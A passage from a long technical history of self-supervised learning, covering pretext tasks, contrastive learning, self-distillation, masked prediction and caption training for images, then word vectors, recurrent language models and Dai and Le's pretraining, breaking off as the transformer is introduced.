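Removing any of the precautions made the network better at puzzles and worse at detecting objects. A falling loss on the pretext task is therefore poor evidence that the representation is improving.

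The difficulty of the puzzles also affected the detection score. With only seven arrangements to choose from, the network solved 98% of puzzles but scored 49.6 on detection. With 1,000 very different arrangements, it solved 71% and scored 53.2. When the 1,000 arrangements were too similar, it solved 54% and scored 50.2, probably because many of the puzzles had become ambiguous.

### Rival tasks

Researchers tried many other pretext tasks between 2014 and 2016. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained exemplar networks to recognise distorted copies of an image patch, treating each patch as its own class. These networks slightly outperformed DCGAN on CIFAR-10, but the method is awkward to use with millions of photographs because every new patch adds a class.

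In *Learning to See by Moving*, Agrawal, Carreira and Malik (2015) trained a network to estimate how a car-mounted camera had moved between two frames. The car's sensors had already recorded the motion, so nobody had to label the images. After the network was pretrained on about 20,000 images, a classifier using its features sorted photographs into 397 types of scene with 12.4% accuracy, given 20 labelled examples of each type. Pretraining on 20,000 labelled ImageNet photographs gave 12.6%, and on a million gave 37.6%. Camera motion was therefore about as useful as labels for the same number of images, but there was no public collection of such recordings on the scale of ImageNet.

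Wang and Gupta (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos*, tracked moving patches through 100,000 YouTube videos. If a patch contains a dog at the start of a track, it probably contains the same dog 30 frames later. The representations of those two patches should therefore be closer to each other than to that of a random patch from another video. With D for the distance between two representations, the loss is

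max(0, D(start, end) − D(start, random) + 0.5)

which is zero once the random patch is at least 0.5 further away than the end of the track. On VOC 2012, a later version of the benchmark, three of these networks together scored 52.0, against 54.4 for three networks pretrained on labels. Wang and Gupta called this "tantalizingly close". But the three networks with labels had gone through a shorter round of fine-tuning. A single one scored 52.3 when it was fine-tuned for as long as the tracking networks, and a single tracking network scored only 47.5.

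In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) removed up to a quarter of each photograph and trained a network to fill in the missing pixels. This task also had a shortcut when the hole was always a square in the middle, because the network learned features specific to the square's edge. The researchers therefore switched to holes in random places.

Inpainting scored 44.5 on detection, about a point above well-scaled random weights and well below the patch task. By the reasoning behind LeCun's cake, it should have taught the network far more than the patch task, because filling a hole means predicting about 15,000 numbers per photograph, while choosing one of eight positions provides only 3 bits. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since inpainting trained for 14 hours and the patch task for four weeks. But an ordinary autoencoder scored 41.9, below random weights, which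 is further evidence that reconstructing pixels was a poor way to learn about objects.

*Colorful Image Colorization* and *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization*, both from March 2016, proposed colouring grey photographs. To do this convincingly, a network has to distinguish grass from water, for instance. The network in *Colorful Image Colorization* chose among separate colours, which gave more vivid results than minimising the squared error. People shown its version next to the original for one second mistook the original for the fake 32% of the time. Perfect colouring would give 50%.

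The detection scores on VOC 2007 were as follows. They include rescaling wherever it helped:

| Pretraining | Detection score | Pretraining time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 43.4 | Under a minute |
| K-means | 45.6 | 54 seconds |
| Autoencoder | 41.9 | 14 hours |
| Camera motion | 43.9 | 10 hours |
| Inpainting | 44.5 | 14 hours |
| Colouring | 46.9 | Not given |
| Tracking in video | 47.4 | 1 week |
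| Patch positions | 51.1 | 4 weeks |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 53.2 | 2.5 days |
| ImageNet labels | 56.8 | 3 days |

Small differences in this table don't mean much. The colouring paper gives its result as 46.9 in its table but 47.9 in its text. Noroozi and Favaro tested their detector on each photograph at several sizes, while Krähenbühl and colleagues used a single size, which may explain part of the jigsaw method's lead. Still, none of the tasks matched training on ImageNet labels, and several did no better than 54 seconds of k-means.

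### What the gap measured

These scores come from fine-tuning, which can improve poor features. *Colorful Image Colorization* also reports how well networks identified the kinds of object in VOC photographs. When fine-tuning could change every layer, the colouring network scored 65.9 and the network pretrained on labels scored 79.9, a gap of 14 points. When only the final layer could learn, as in a linear probe, they scored 52.4 and 76.8, a gap of 24 points. Wang and Gupta's features also did much worse without fine-tuning, scoring 26.1 on detection against 40.4 for features learned from labels.

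The gap also depended on how many labels the competing method had. In *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, a dissertation on colouring and other methods, Larsson (2017) reported that a large collection of unlabelled images could entirely replace labelled ones, but only up to a certain number of labelled images. This fits the results with camera motion. ImageNet was hard to beat partly because people had already labelled more than a million photographs, and because those labels covered the same kinds of object as the detection test. There was hardly any gap when the task was to estimate the angles of walls and floors.

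In another respect, the comparison made the pretext tasks look better than they were. Doersch and colleagues ignored ImageNet's labels, but people had selected its photographs to show particular kinds of object. An ImageNet photograph is therefore more likely than a frame from a security camera to show a dog clearly. Wang and Gupta's videos had a similar advantage, because other researchers had found them by searching YouTube for thousands of keywords.

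To see how much this mattered, Doersch and colleagues repeated their pretraining on two million photographs chosen at random from an automatically compiled Flickr collection. The detection score was 44.2, compared with 46.3 for pretraining on ImageNet and 39.8 for random weights. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore remained without ImageNet's selection. The researchers called the experiment preliminary, and Flickr photographs are not a random sample of possible scenes, because people usually choose a subject to photograph.

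## How the gap in images narrowed after 2018

Better networks raised scores on the pretext tasks of 2015 but barely narrowed the gap with supervised pretraining. In 2017 Carl Doersch and Andrew Zisserman repeated the patch task with a residual network of about 100 layers. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the new network scored 66.8 on VOC 2007 detection, up from 46.3. The same network scored 74.2 when pretrained on ImageNet labels, a gap of 7.4 points, compared with 7.9 in 2015. The gap closed only after researchers replaced the pretext tasks with contrastive learning, self-distillation and masked prediction.

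### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network on photographs without labels such as "dog". The training program makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph, and the network learns to give these two views similar representations and to give views of other photographs different ones. For a photograph of a dog, one view might show the head with a greenish tint, and the other might show most of the body, slightly blurred.

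The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The program takes a batch of 4,096 photographs and makes two views of each by random cropping, colour changes and blurring. A residual network turns each view into a representation h. A small extra network, the projection head, then turns h into a shorter list of numbers, z. The similarity of two views is the cosine of the angle between their z's, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Every view has one positive, the other view of the same photograph, and 8,190 negatives, the views of all the other photographs. Its loss is

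−log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sₙ/τ)) ]

where s₊ is the similarity to the positive, each sₙ is the similarity to a negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction in the brackets is the probability that the network gives to the correct partner.

For example, suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and there are just two negatives, both with a similarity of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the positive gets a probability of

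e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 2e^0.1) ≈ 0.53

and at a temperature of 0.1 it gets

e^9 / (e^9 + 2e^1) ≈ 0.999

At the lower temperature the loss is almost zero, so this easy example hardly changes the weights. But if one of the negatives had a similarity of 0.8, the probability would drop to 0.73. A low temperature therefore concentrates the training on images that the network nearly confuses. Temperature also matters when there are thousands of negatives, because at a temperature of 1 with 8,190 negatives, the positive could never get a probability above 0.1%, even if all the negatives pointed in the opposite direction. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a linear probe on ImageNet was 58.0% accurate after training at a temperature of 1, 64.4% at 0.1 and 59.7% at 0.05.

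Dosovitskiy's exemplar networks had used a similar idea, but contrastive learning compares representations directly, so it doesn't need a separate class for each image. In 2018, Aaron van den Oord and two colleagues introduced contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which used a similar loss to pick out the representation of a nearby part of the same image.

More negatives generally help, but a graphics processor can only hold so many images at once. He and colleagues' method, MoCo, gets around this by keeping a queue of 65,536 representations from recent batches. If the network changed quickly, the older representations in the queue would no longer be comparable with the new ones. MoCo therefore computes them with a second network, whose weights follow those of the first slowly:

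θ₂ ← mθ₂ + (1 − m)θ₁

With m = 0.999, the second network moves only a thousandth of the way towards the first at each step. When the researchers set m to 0, so that the second network was always an exact copy, training failed altogether.

### Collapse, and learning without negatives

A network trained only to make two views of a photograph similar could succeed by giving every image the same representation, which researchers call collapse. Negatives prevent this by giving collapse a higher loss. In the example with two negatives, a collapsed network would give each of the three candidates a probability of 1/3, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. The network that separated them at a temperature of 1 had a loss of 0.64.

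Self-distillation doesn't use negatives. It uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, which receive different views of a photograph. The student learns to predict the teacher's output. The teacher doesn't learn from the loss. Its weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, as in MoCo. DeepMind's BYOL, from 2020, was an early success. Its student has an extra layer or two for predicting the teacher's representation. The networks could still minimise the loss perfectly by giving every photograph the same representation, but in practice training doesn't lead to this, and researchers can only partly explain why.

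DINO, which researchers at Facebook published in 2021, has more explicit protection. Its networks sort images into thousands of categories that nobody has defined. If the teacher gives category k a probability of tₖ and the student gives it sₖ, the loss is

−Σ tₖ log sₖ

The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student may have to predict from a dog's ear how the teacher will classify the whole dog.

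DINO could collapse by putting every image in one category, or by spreading the probability evenly over all categories for every image. To prevent the first, training subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, so that no category can dominate. To prevent the second, it uses a low temperature for the teacher, which concentrates the probability on fewer categories. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) replaced the running average with a procedure that balances the categories within each batch, and added a small penalty that spreads the representations apart. They described the earlier protections against collapse as heuristics.

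### Masked prediction

Masked prediction trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. This had worked poorly in the inpainting networks of 2016, but it became much more useful with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers then update each patch's numbers using those of all the others. A transformer can leave out the hidden patches, whereas a convolutional network needs placeholder values for the missing pixels.

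The masked autoencoder (MAE), published in 2021, hides 75% of an image's patches. An encoder processes the remaining quarter, and a smaller decoder predicts the missing pixels. With so much hidden, extending nearby texture is often not enough to fill the gaps. The pixels to be predicted are fixed and differ from image to image, so a network that collapsed to representing every image the same way couldn't reconstruct them.

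MAE still has to predict details like fur and grass, which is the old objection to reconstruction. Its representations do much worse under a linear probe than the best ones from self-distillation, but they are a strong starting point for fine-tuning. Other methods predict a teacher's representations of the hidden patches instead of their pixels. This makes collapse possible again, so they need protections like DINO's. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine this kind of masked prediction with self-distillation on whole images.

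### Winning at detection

MoCo was the first method without labels to beat supervised pretraining on VOC detection by the benchmark's standard measure, at least among those He and colleagues compared. They pretrained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet photographs, using the labels for supervised pretraining but not for MoCo, and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 VOC photographs. MoCo scored 74.9 and supervised pretraining 74.4.

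The standard measure accepts a box if it overlaps the hand-drawn box by at least 50%. The difference was much larger on a stricter measure, which averages scores over thresholds from 50% to 95%. MoCo scored 46.6 on it and supervised pretraining scored 42.4. With about 16,500 photographs for fine-tuning, MoCo scored 55.9 and supervised pretraining 53.5. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram photographs raised MoCo's score to 57.2.

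MoCo thus gained most where boxes had to be precise. One likely reason is that training with labels teaches a network to identify the dog but not to record exactly where it ends. MoCo's lead depended on the design of the detector, and on COCO, a larger detection benchmark, it was only 0.2 to 0.7 points after the longer of two fine-tuning schedules. Supervised pretraining was still better by at least 0.8 points at assigning every pixel in VOC photographs to a category.

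The same MoCo network was only 60.6% accurate under a linear probe on ImageNet, about 16 points behind supervised training. By that measure alone, supervised training still looked far ahead in 2019.

### The ImageNet scores

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues collected the results for networks with up to 375 million weights, and Siméoni and colleagues collected those for networks with a billion or more. All scores except those in the first row come from linear probes.

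| Training | Weights in the network | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 24 million | 1.3 million | 75.4–77.1% |
| MoCo | 24 million | 1.3 million | 60.6% |
| CPC v2 | 24 million | 1.3 million | 63.8% |
| SimCLR | 24 million | 1.3 million | 69.3% |
| MoCo | 375 million | 1.3 million | 68.6% |
| CPC v2 | 305 million | 1.3 million | 71.5% |
| SimCLR | 375 million | 1.3 million | 76.5% |
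| MAE | 0.6 billion | 1.3 million | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 87.3% |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 88.4% |
| Captions (SigLIP 2) | 1 billion | Over 40 billion pairs seen | 89.1% |
| Google's private labels | 2 billion | 3–4 billion | 89.0% |
| Google's private labels | 22 billion | 3–4 billion | 89.5% |

The MAE figure comes from *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), by Fan, Tong and colleagues. They also measured DINOv2 and got 86.0%, so differences of about a point may come from how researchers run the test. The results with Google's private labels come from a slightly different test.

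SimCLR matched the accuracy of a supervised network with 24 million weights, but it used 375 million to do so. At equal size, it was about 7 points behind. Later results are better evidence that the gap has nearly closed. DINOv3 is within about a point of networks trained on billions of labels or captions. On a version of ImageNet with more carefully checked labels, it scored 90.4%, against 90.5% for SigLIP 2 and 90.9% for the largest supervised network. The DINOv3 release included an ImageNet classifier only for the largest model. *CanViT* (2026) trained new classifiers on top of five smaller versions, and their accuracy on the checked labels was at least as high as the published figures.

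Unlabelled images help even more when labels are scarce, as the theory suggests. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SimCLR with 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 images per class. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a same-sized network trained only on those labels.

### What closed the gap

The training objective made a large difference on its own. Solving jigsaw puzzles was the best pretext task in 2016. When other researchers repeated it with a 50-layer residual network, it scored 9.1 points lower on VOC detection than pretraining with labels. MoCo, trained on the same photographs with a network of the same depth, scored half a point higher than pretraining with labels. Fine-tuning details also differed between the studies, but each method was compared with its own supervised baseline.

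Augmentation, the random alteration of the images, mattered just as much. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, no single type of alteration produced good representations, even when the network could match the views almost perfectly. With cropping alone, the network can match two crops of a photograph by their colours, which are usually similar, much as it could use colour fringes to locate Doersch's patches. Changing the colours prevents this. As the researchers strengthened the colour changes, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Researchers who had tuned their augmentations on supervised networks could therefore easily have missed the benefit of stronger colour changes.

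The projection head also improved accuracy by more than 10 points compared with applying the loss directly to h. Chen and colleagues think this is because the loss encourages the network to discard whatever differs between two views, such as colour, and the head can discard this information while h keeps it. They tested this by also rotating images during training. A classifier could identify the rotation 67.6% of the time from h, but only 25.6% of the time from the head's output, about the same as guessing.

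Longer training and larger networks narrowed the gap, but both required more computing power. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 64.5% after 100 passes through ImageNet to 69.3% after 1,000, whereas supervised networks gained nothing from training longer. Making the network four times as wide added another 7.2 points, and although supervised networks also improve with size, they improve less.

More data made a large difference only when researchers chose it well or had networks large enough to use it. Moving from a million ImageNet photographs to a billion from Instagram improved MoCo's results only slightly, and Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that their method wasn't making full use of the data. Fan and colleagues found that networks with 1 to 5 billion weights all did about equally well when trained on ImageNet alone, but improved steadily with size when trained on two billion web images.

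Scale also created a new problem. When Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 for longer, its classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category. Patches with nothing in common had begun to look alike to the network. The researchers' remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the current network with an earlier version of itself. If each row of the matrix X represents one patch, XXᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of patches, and the additional loss is

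‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²

where X₀ comes from the earlier version. The representations may change, but a dog's left ear has to stay about as similar to its right ear, and as different from the grass, as before. This raised the score on a segmentation benchmark called ADE20K from 50.3 to 55.7, and cost about 0.3 points of ImageNet accuracy. *CODI* (2026) reports an alternative that beats Gram anchoring by 1.2 to 2.9 points in small networks.

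No experiment separates all these factors. Better augmentation, the projection head and longer training accounted for most of contrastive learning's rise from about 60% to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet with a 50-layer network. Larger networks added the next 7 points. The later rise to 88% came with transformers, billions of weights and far more photographs, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

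### Human knowledge in the training

People arguably still supervise these methods indirectly, by choosing the augmentations. Researchers change the colours in training images because they know that a dog remains a dog in greenish light, but a model that learns to ignore colour would be worse at sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. SimCLR's frozen features were 8 to 9 points worse than supervised ones at distinguishing bird species and car models. The choice of augmentations may explain this, but so may the lack of labels, and the difference disappeared after fine-tuning.

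The objection is correct, but choosing a few alterations for all photographs takes far less human effort than labelling a million of them. Supervised networks use augmentation too, and masked prediction needs less augmentation. Fan and colleagues trained MAE, which relies on little more than cropping and masking, on two billion web images. They then attached the network to a language model to answer questions about pictures. With a billion weights, the MAE network scored 49.2 and a network trained with DINOv2's method scored 49.0. With 5 billion weights, MAE scored 51.5 and DINOv2's method scored 52.8.

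A more serious objection is that people help choose the photographs. The Instagram images for MoCo came from about 1,500 hashtags related to ImageNet's classes. Siméoni and colleagues began with 17 billion Instagram images and used clustering to select 1.7 billion that covered many subjects evenly. They added some existing datasets, as well as images that resembled those in existing datasets. One in ten training batches contained only ImageNet photographs, without their labels.

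They measured how much this mattered by training networks for a shorter time on different collections:

| Training images | ImageNet | Plant and animal species | Landmarks in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Selected by clustering | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Selected by similarity to existing datasets | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selection therefore added only 2.4 points on ImageNet, but 17 points on species and 23 on landmarks. The clustering was automatic, so people didn't have to judge each image. But even the "unselected" images were ones that people had chosen to post on Instagram, which had also removed harmful content.

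### Captions as supervision

Some researchers trained models without labels, while others used text that people had already written. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. It uses one network for images and another for text, trained with a contrastive loss in which the positive for each image is its own caption and the negatives are the other captions in the batch.

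CLIP can classify photographs without further training. Someone who wants to find dogs can compare each image with the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and pick the closer one. Networks trained on images alone can't do this, because nothing connects their representations with words. Captions are easier to collect than labels, but they are still human descriptions of what is in the picture, so part of the progress in images after 2018 came from a plentiful new kind of supervision. Caption-trained networks also became the usual image encoders in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images.

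Networks without captions did worse at that task, but they had usually learned from different images. Fan and colleagues removed this difference by training both kinds on the same two billion web images. CLIP received the captions, and their own series, Web-DINO, used DINOv2's method on the images alone. They then connected each frozen network to the same language model, trained the language model to use its output, and tested it on 16 sets of questions. The average scores were:

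| Weights in the image network | Web-DINO, images only | CLIP, images and captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 |

Web-DINO improved with every increase in size, while CLIP barely changed. At the largest size, Web-DINO led by less than a point. CLIP's scores vary almost as much from one size to the next, so it is safer to say that Web-DINO caught up with CLIP than that it overtook it. Captions still helped with reading text and charts, where CLIP led by about 4 points at 7 billion weights.

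The type of training image made a big difference there. Fan and colleagues trained a Web-DINO network of 2 billion weights only on the 1.3% of images containing charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the total amount of training the same. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP network of the same size trained on everything. But they used a language model to find those images, so human language affected the training through the choice of data.

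The comparison also matched the training images but not the computation. DINOv2's method processes about ten crops of each image, while CLIP normally processes one. The best caption-trained networks still scored higher with far fewer weights. SigLIP 2 scored 62.0 with about 400 million weights, after seeing 45 billion image-caption pairs. The best Web-DINO network scored 59.9 with 7 billion weights, after seeing 8 billion images. It also used larger images, 518 pixels across compared with 384 for SigLIP 2.

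*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that visual representations do not need language supervision. The results support that claim for the image network, but the language model still had to learn from human-written text how to use the network.

Training on images alone is clearly better for tasks that depend on exact position. With frozen features and a linear classifier, DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20K and SigLIP 2 scored 42.7. Siméoni and colleagues also used labelled boxes to train an object detector on top of the frozen DINOv3 network. It scored 66.1 on COCO, against 66.0 for the best rival they tested, whose image network was not frozen.

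The results for robots are less clear. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a network that was trained by masked prediction on 4.5 million images and then helped robots learn from a few demonstrations. It worked better than CLIP or a network trained on ImageNet labels. But the survey also cites a study in which a simple network without pretraining could match frozen pretrained ones on a range of tasks.

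By 2026 many developers were combining the approaches. One reason, according to *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026), is that any single objective may favour some information over the rest. For example, DINOv2 may capture objects well, while pixel reconstruction may preserve fine spatial detail. According to *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026), SigLIP 2 adds self-supervised objectives to its training on captions. Another network, C-RADIOv4, learns to reproduce the features of DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and SAM 3, which outlines objects.

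## Predicting the next word

Unlabelled text transformed the study of language sooner and more thoroughly than unlabelled photographs transformed the study of images. Most of the progress came from training networks on the simple task of predicting the next word from the beginning of a text. This is self-supervised learning, because the text supplies its own targets. If the network has read "the dog" and the next word in the text is "was", the correct answer is "was". A book of 100,000 words provides almost 100,000 training examples.

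### Perplexity on a four-word sentence

A language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and its loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a model reads "The dog was barking" one word at a time:

| Next word | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| dog | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| was | 0.25 | 1.39 |
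| barking | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The average loss is the cross-entropy, here about 2.30 nats per word. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy:

e^2.30 ≈ 10

On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A model that spread its probability evenly over 10,000 words would have a perplexity of 10,000. If our model had given "barking" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, its perplexity would have dropped to 8.4. If it had given any of the four words a probability of zero, its perplexity would have been infinite.

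Researchers therefore had an agreed score for this kind of unsupervised learning, which they lacked for images. But perplexities are comparable only between models tested on the same text with the same vocabulary, and they don't measure what else a model can do.

### Word vectors

The best-known unsupervised method for text in 2015 didn't model sentences at all. word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and other researchers at Google released in 2013, learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word. In its skip-gram version, the model sees one word and predicts the words near it. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave the quantity to maximise as

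(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

where wₜ is the t-th of the text's T words, and j runs over nearby positions, for example from −5 to 5, leaving out 0. Each word has a vector v for predicting its neighbours and a vector u for being predicted. The probability of the neighbour o, given the word i, is

p(o|i) = e^(uₒ·vᵢ) / Σ e^(u_w·vᵢ)

where the sum covers every word w in the vocabulary. "Dog" and "cat" end up with similar vectors because both have to predict words like "vet" and "fur".

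The sum is slow to compute because the vocabulary in these experiments had 692,000 words. Mikolov and colleagues replaced it with negative sampling, in which the model only has to distinguish the real neighbour from a few random words. Training on a billion words of news then took as little as 14 minutes.

The vectors became famous for solving analogies. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose closest word is "queen". They wrote almost 20,000 such questions. Skip-gram vectors gave the right answer to 55% of those about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. Vectors from a recurrent language model that had taken eight weeks to train on the same text were right on 9% and 36%. In their 2015 tutorial, Hinton and colleagues called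 these "analogical representations for free".

The analogy results depended partly on a rule in the standard method, which excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule. The method then usually returned "scream" when the question was which word relates to "scream" as "debugging" relates to "debug". Across all the questions, it returned the word being asked about in 93% of cases and another word from the question in a further 5%.

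Linzen also tried ignoring the analogy and picking the nearest neighbour of the word being asked about. With the usual rule in place, this found the right plural 70% of the time, because "bananas" is close to "banana". Subtracting the difference between singular and plural, when the analogy called for adding it, still worked 45% of the time. Over all types of question, however, the analogy method scored about 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the directions between words did carry information.

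*Analogies Explained* (2019) gives a mathematical reason for this: "queen" lies near "king" − "man" + "woman" to the extent that the pair "man" and "queen" can stand in for the pair "king" and "woman", with further errors that depend on how the words in each pair are related. Analogies therefore reflect which words occur together. They don't show that a system can follow an argument or even read a sentence. Word2vec also gives "bark" the same vector whether it refers to a dog's bark or a tree's.

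### Recurrent language models

A recurrent network carries a summary of what it has read, the hidden state, from each word to the next. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which also has memory cells. At each step, a cell's content c changes according to

cₜ = f cₜ₋₁ + i g

where g is new content, and f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current word and the hidden state. When f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell keeps its content. A cell can therefore record that a quotation has begun, and hold on to that until it ends.

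In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) trained LSTMs on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection with about 930,000 words of training text. Larger networks had tended to memorise this text. They found that dropout prevents this if it disturbs only the connections between layers and not the network's memory. Perplexity fell from 114.5 to 78.4, and averaging the predictions of 38 networks lowered it to 68.7. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", one of these networks produced "that only if an end would be of the whole supplier".

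Progress continued in small steps. In December 2015, *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* reported 73.4 for a single network, and *Zoneout* (2016), which disturbed the network in a different way, improved a score from 78.4 to 77.4. Larger data sets allowed larger gains. In February 2016, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, by Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, cut the single-model record on a benchmark of about a billion words from 51.3 to 30.0.

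In May 2015, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a popular blog post on recurrent networks that predict the next character instead of the next word. His networks learned to spell from scratch. They imitated Shakespeare's plays, mathematical papers and the source code of Linux, with plausible layout and mostly matching brackets, but the content was nonsense. One unit in such a network learned to switch on inside quotation marks and off outside them, although nobody had programmed it to detect quotations.

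Other researchers wanted representations of whole sentences. In *Skip-Thought Vectors* (2015), Kiros, Zhu and colleagues trained a network to encode a sentence from a book and then reconstruct the sentences before and after it. *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015) describes this as skip-gram with sentences in place of words. Kiros and colleagues froze the network and tested its representations with linear models on eight tasks, such as detecting paraphrases.

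### Dai and Le's experiment

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (November 2015), Dai and Le combined pretraining and fine-tuning in the way that later became standard. They trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, then used all its weights as the starting point for a classifier, which they fine-tuned on labelled documents. They tried two pretraining tasks. In one, the LSTM had to predict the next word. In the other, called a sequence autoencoder, it read a whole document and then had to reproduce it from memory.

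They tested the classifiers on film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, messages from internet newsgroups, and short descriptions of Wikipedia entries (DBpedia). The table shows the percentage each one misclassified:

| | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Newsgroups | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 13.5 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| Next-word pretraining | 7.6 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 1.5 |
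| Autoencoder pretraining | 7.2 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 2.3 |
| Best earlier method | 7.4 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 1.7 |

(The text of the paper gives 8.98% for next-word pretraining on IMDB, where its table has 7.64%.)

Pretraining nearly halved the error on IMDB, which had 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 50,000 unlabelled ones. It also stabilized training, which otherwise quickly broke down when the network had more units or the training signal passed back through more words. Starting with only word2vec vectors gave a higher error, 10.0%, so pretraining the rest of the network also helped.

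The most important result was on the small Rotten Tomatoes data set, where the error fell from 20.3% to 16.7% when Dai and Le pretrained the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews. Pretraining on the Rotten Tomatoes data itself didn't help. Of seven systems trained on an additional 215,000 labelled phrases, only one did better, with an error of 14.6%. More unlabelled text could therefore make up for much of the lack of labels, which researchers had rarely achieved with photographs.

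The DBpedia result is weaker evidence for pretraining than it looks. Dai and Le got the error down to 1.3% without pretraining, by training the network to predict the category after every character instead of only at the end. With 560,000 labelled examples, better supervised training was enough to reach that error.

### Why few people saw it as the answer

This method used unlabelled text, improved with more of it and worked on several tasks, yet the leading researchers still described unsupervised learning as unsolved. Even Sutskever, who had worked on both word2vec and recurrent language models, took this view in his August 2015 interview with Beyer. Three months later, Dai and Le thanked him for his help.

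One reason is that many people regarded language models as components of other systems. A speech recogniser used one to choose between phrases that sound alike, and a translation system used one to prefer fluent sentences. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) argued that language models had to be scaled up to have an impact in fields such as speech recognition and translation. In that role, even a much better model helped only a little. In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), a model with 21% lower perplexity (73.6 instead of 93.3) only reduced a speech recogniser's word error rate from 8.36% to 7.79%.

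Slow training also mattered. Zaremba and colleagues needed a day on a graphics processor to go through their small collection 55 times, or about 51 million words in all. At that speed, one pass through a billion words would have taken almost three weeks. More processors couldn't easily shorten this, because a recurrent network has to finish one word before starting the next.

The gains from pretraining were modest by the standards of the time. Dai and Le's best result on IMDB beat the previous record by 0.18 percentage points, or 45 of the 25,000 test reviews. Next-word prediction, which later became the dominant pretraining task, did worse than the autoencoder on IMDB, and Dai and Le suggested that it is a "short-term objective" that only teaches the network to predict the next few words. Their results didn't really settle this, since next-word prediction did better on newsgroups and DBpedia.

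Hinton and colleagues gave language its own part of their tutorial, with slides on language models, word vectors and translation, which makes it less convincing that people were too busy with images. But they treated language separately from unsupervised learning, which they discussed later and illustrated mostly with images of digits, house numbers and bedrooms. They also wrote that modern methods train on labelled and unlabelled data jointly, unlike unsupervised pretraining. When Dai and Le tried joint training on IMDB, the error was 14.7%, worse than with no pretraining. Pretraining had become unpopular because of experiments on images, and the same conclusion didn't hold for text.

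Some researchers did build on Dai and Le's next-word pretraining. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) used it and found it very effective on every data set tested. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) first trained the two halves of a translation network as language models, one for each language.

### The transformer

In the same interview with Beyer, Sutskever described attention as a promising direction. An attention model compares a query with every word of the input, gives the highest weights to the most similar words, and takes a weighted average. He warned that this takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the entire input at each step. That is fine for a sentence of 100 words but impractical for a document of 10,000.

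In June 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer and dropped recurrence altogether. Each layer turns every word's representation into a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that word i gives to word j is

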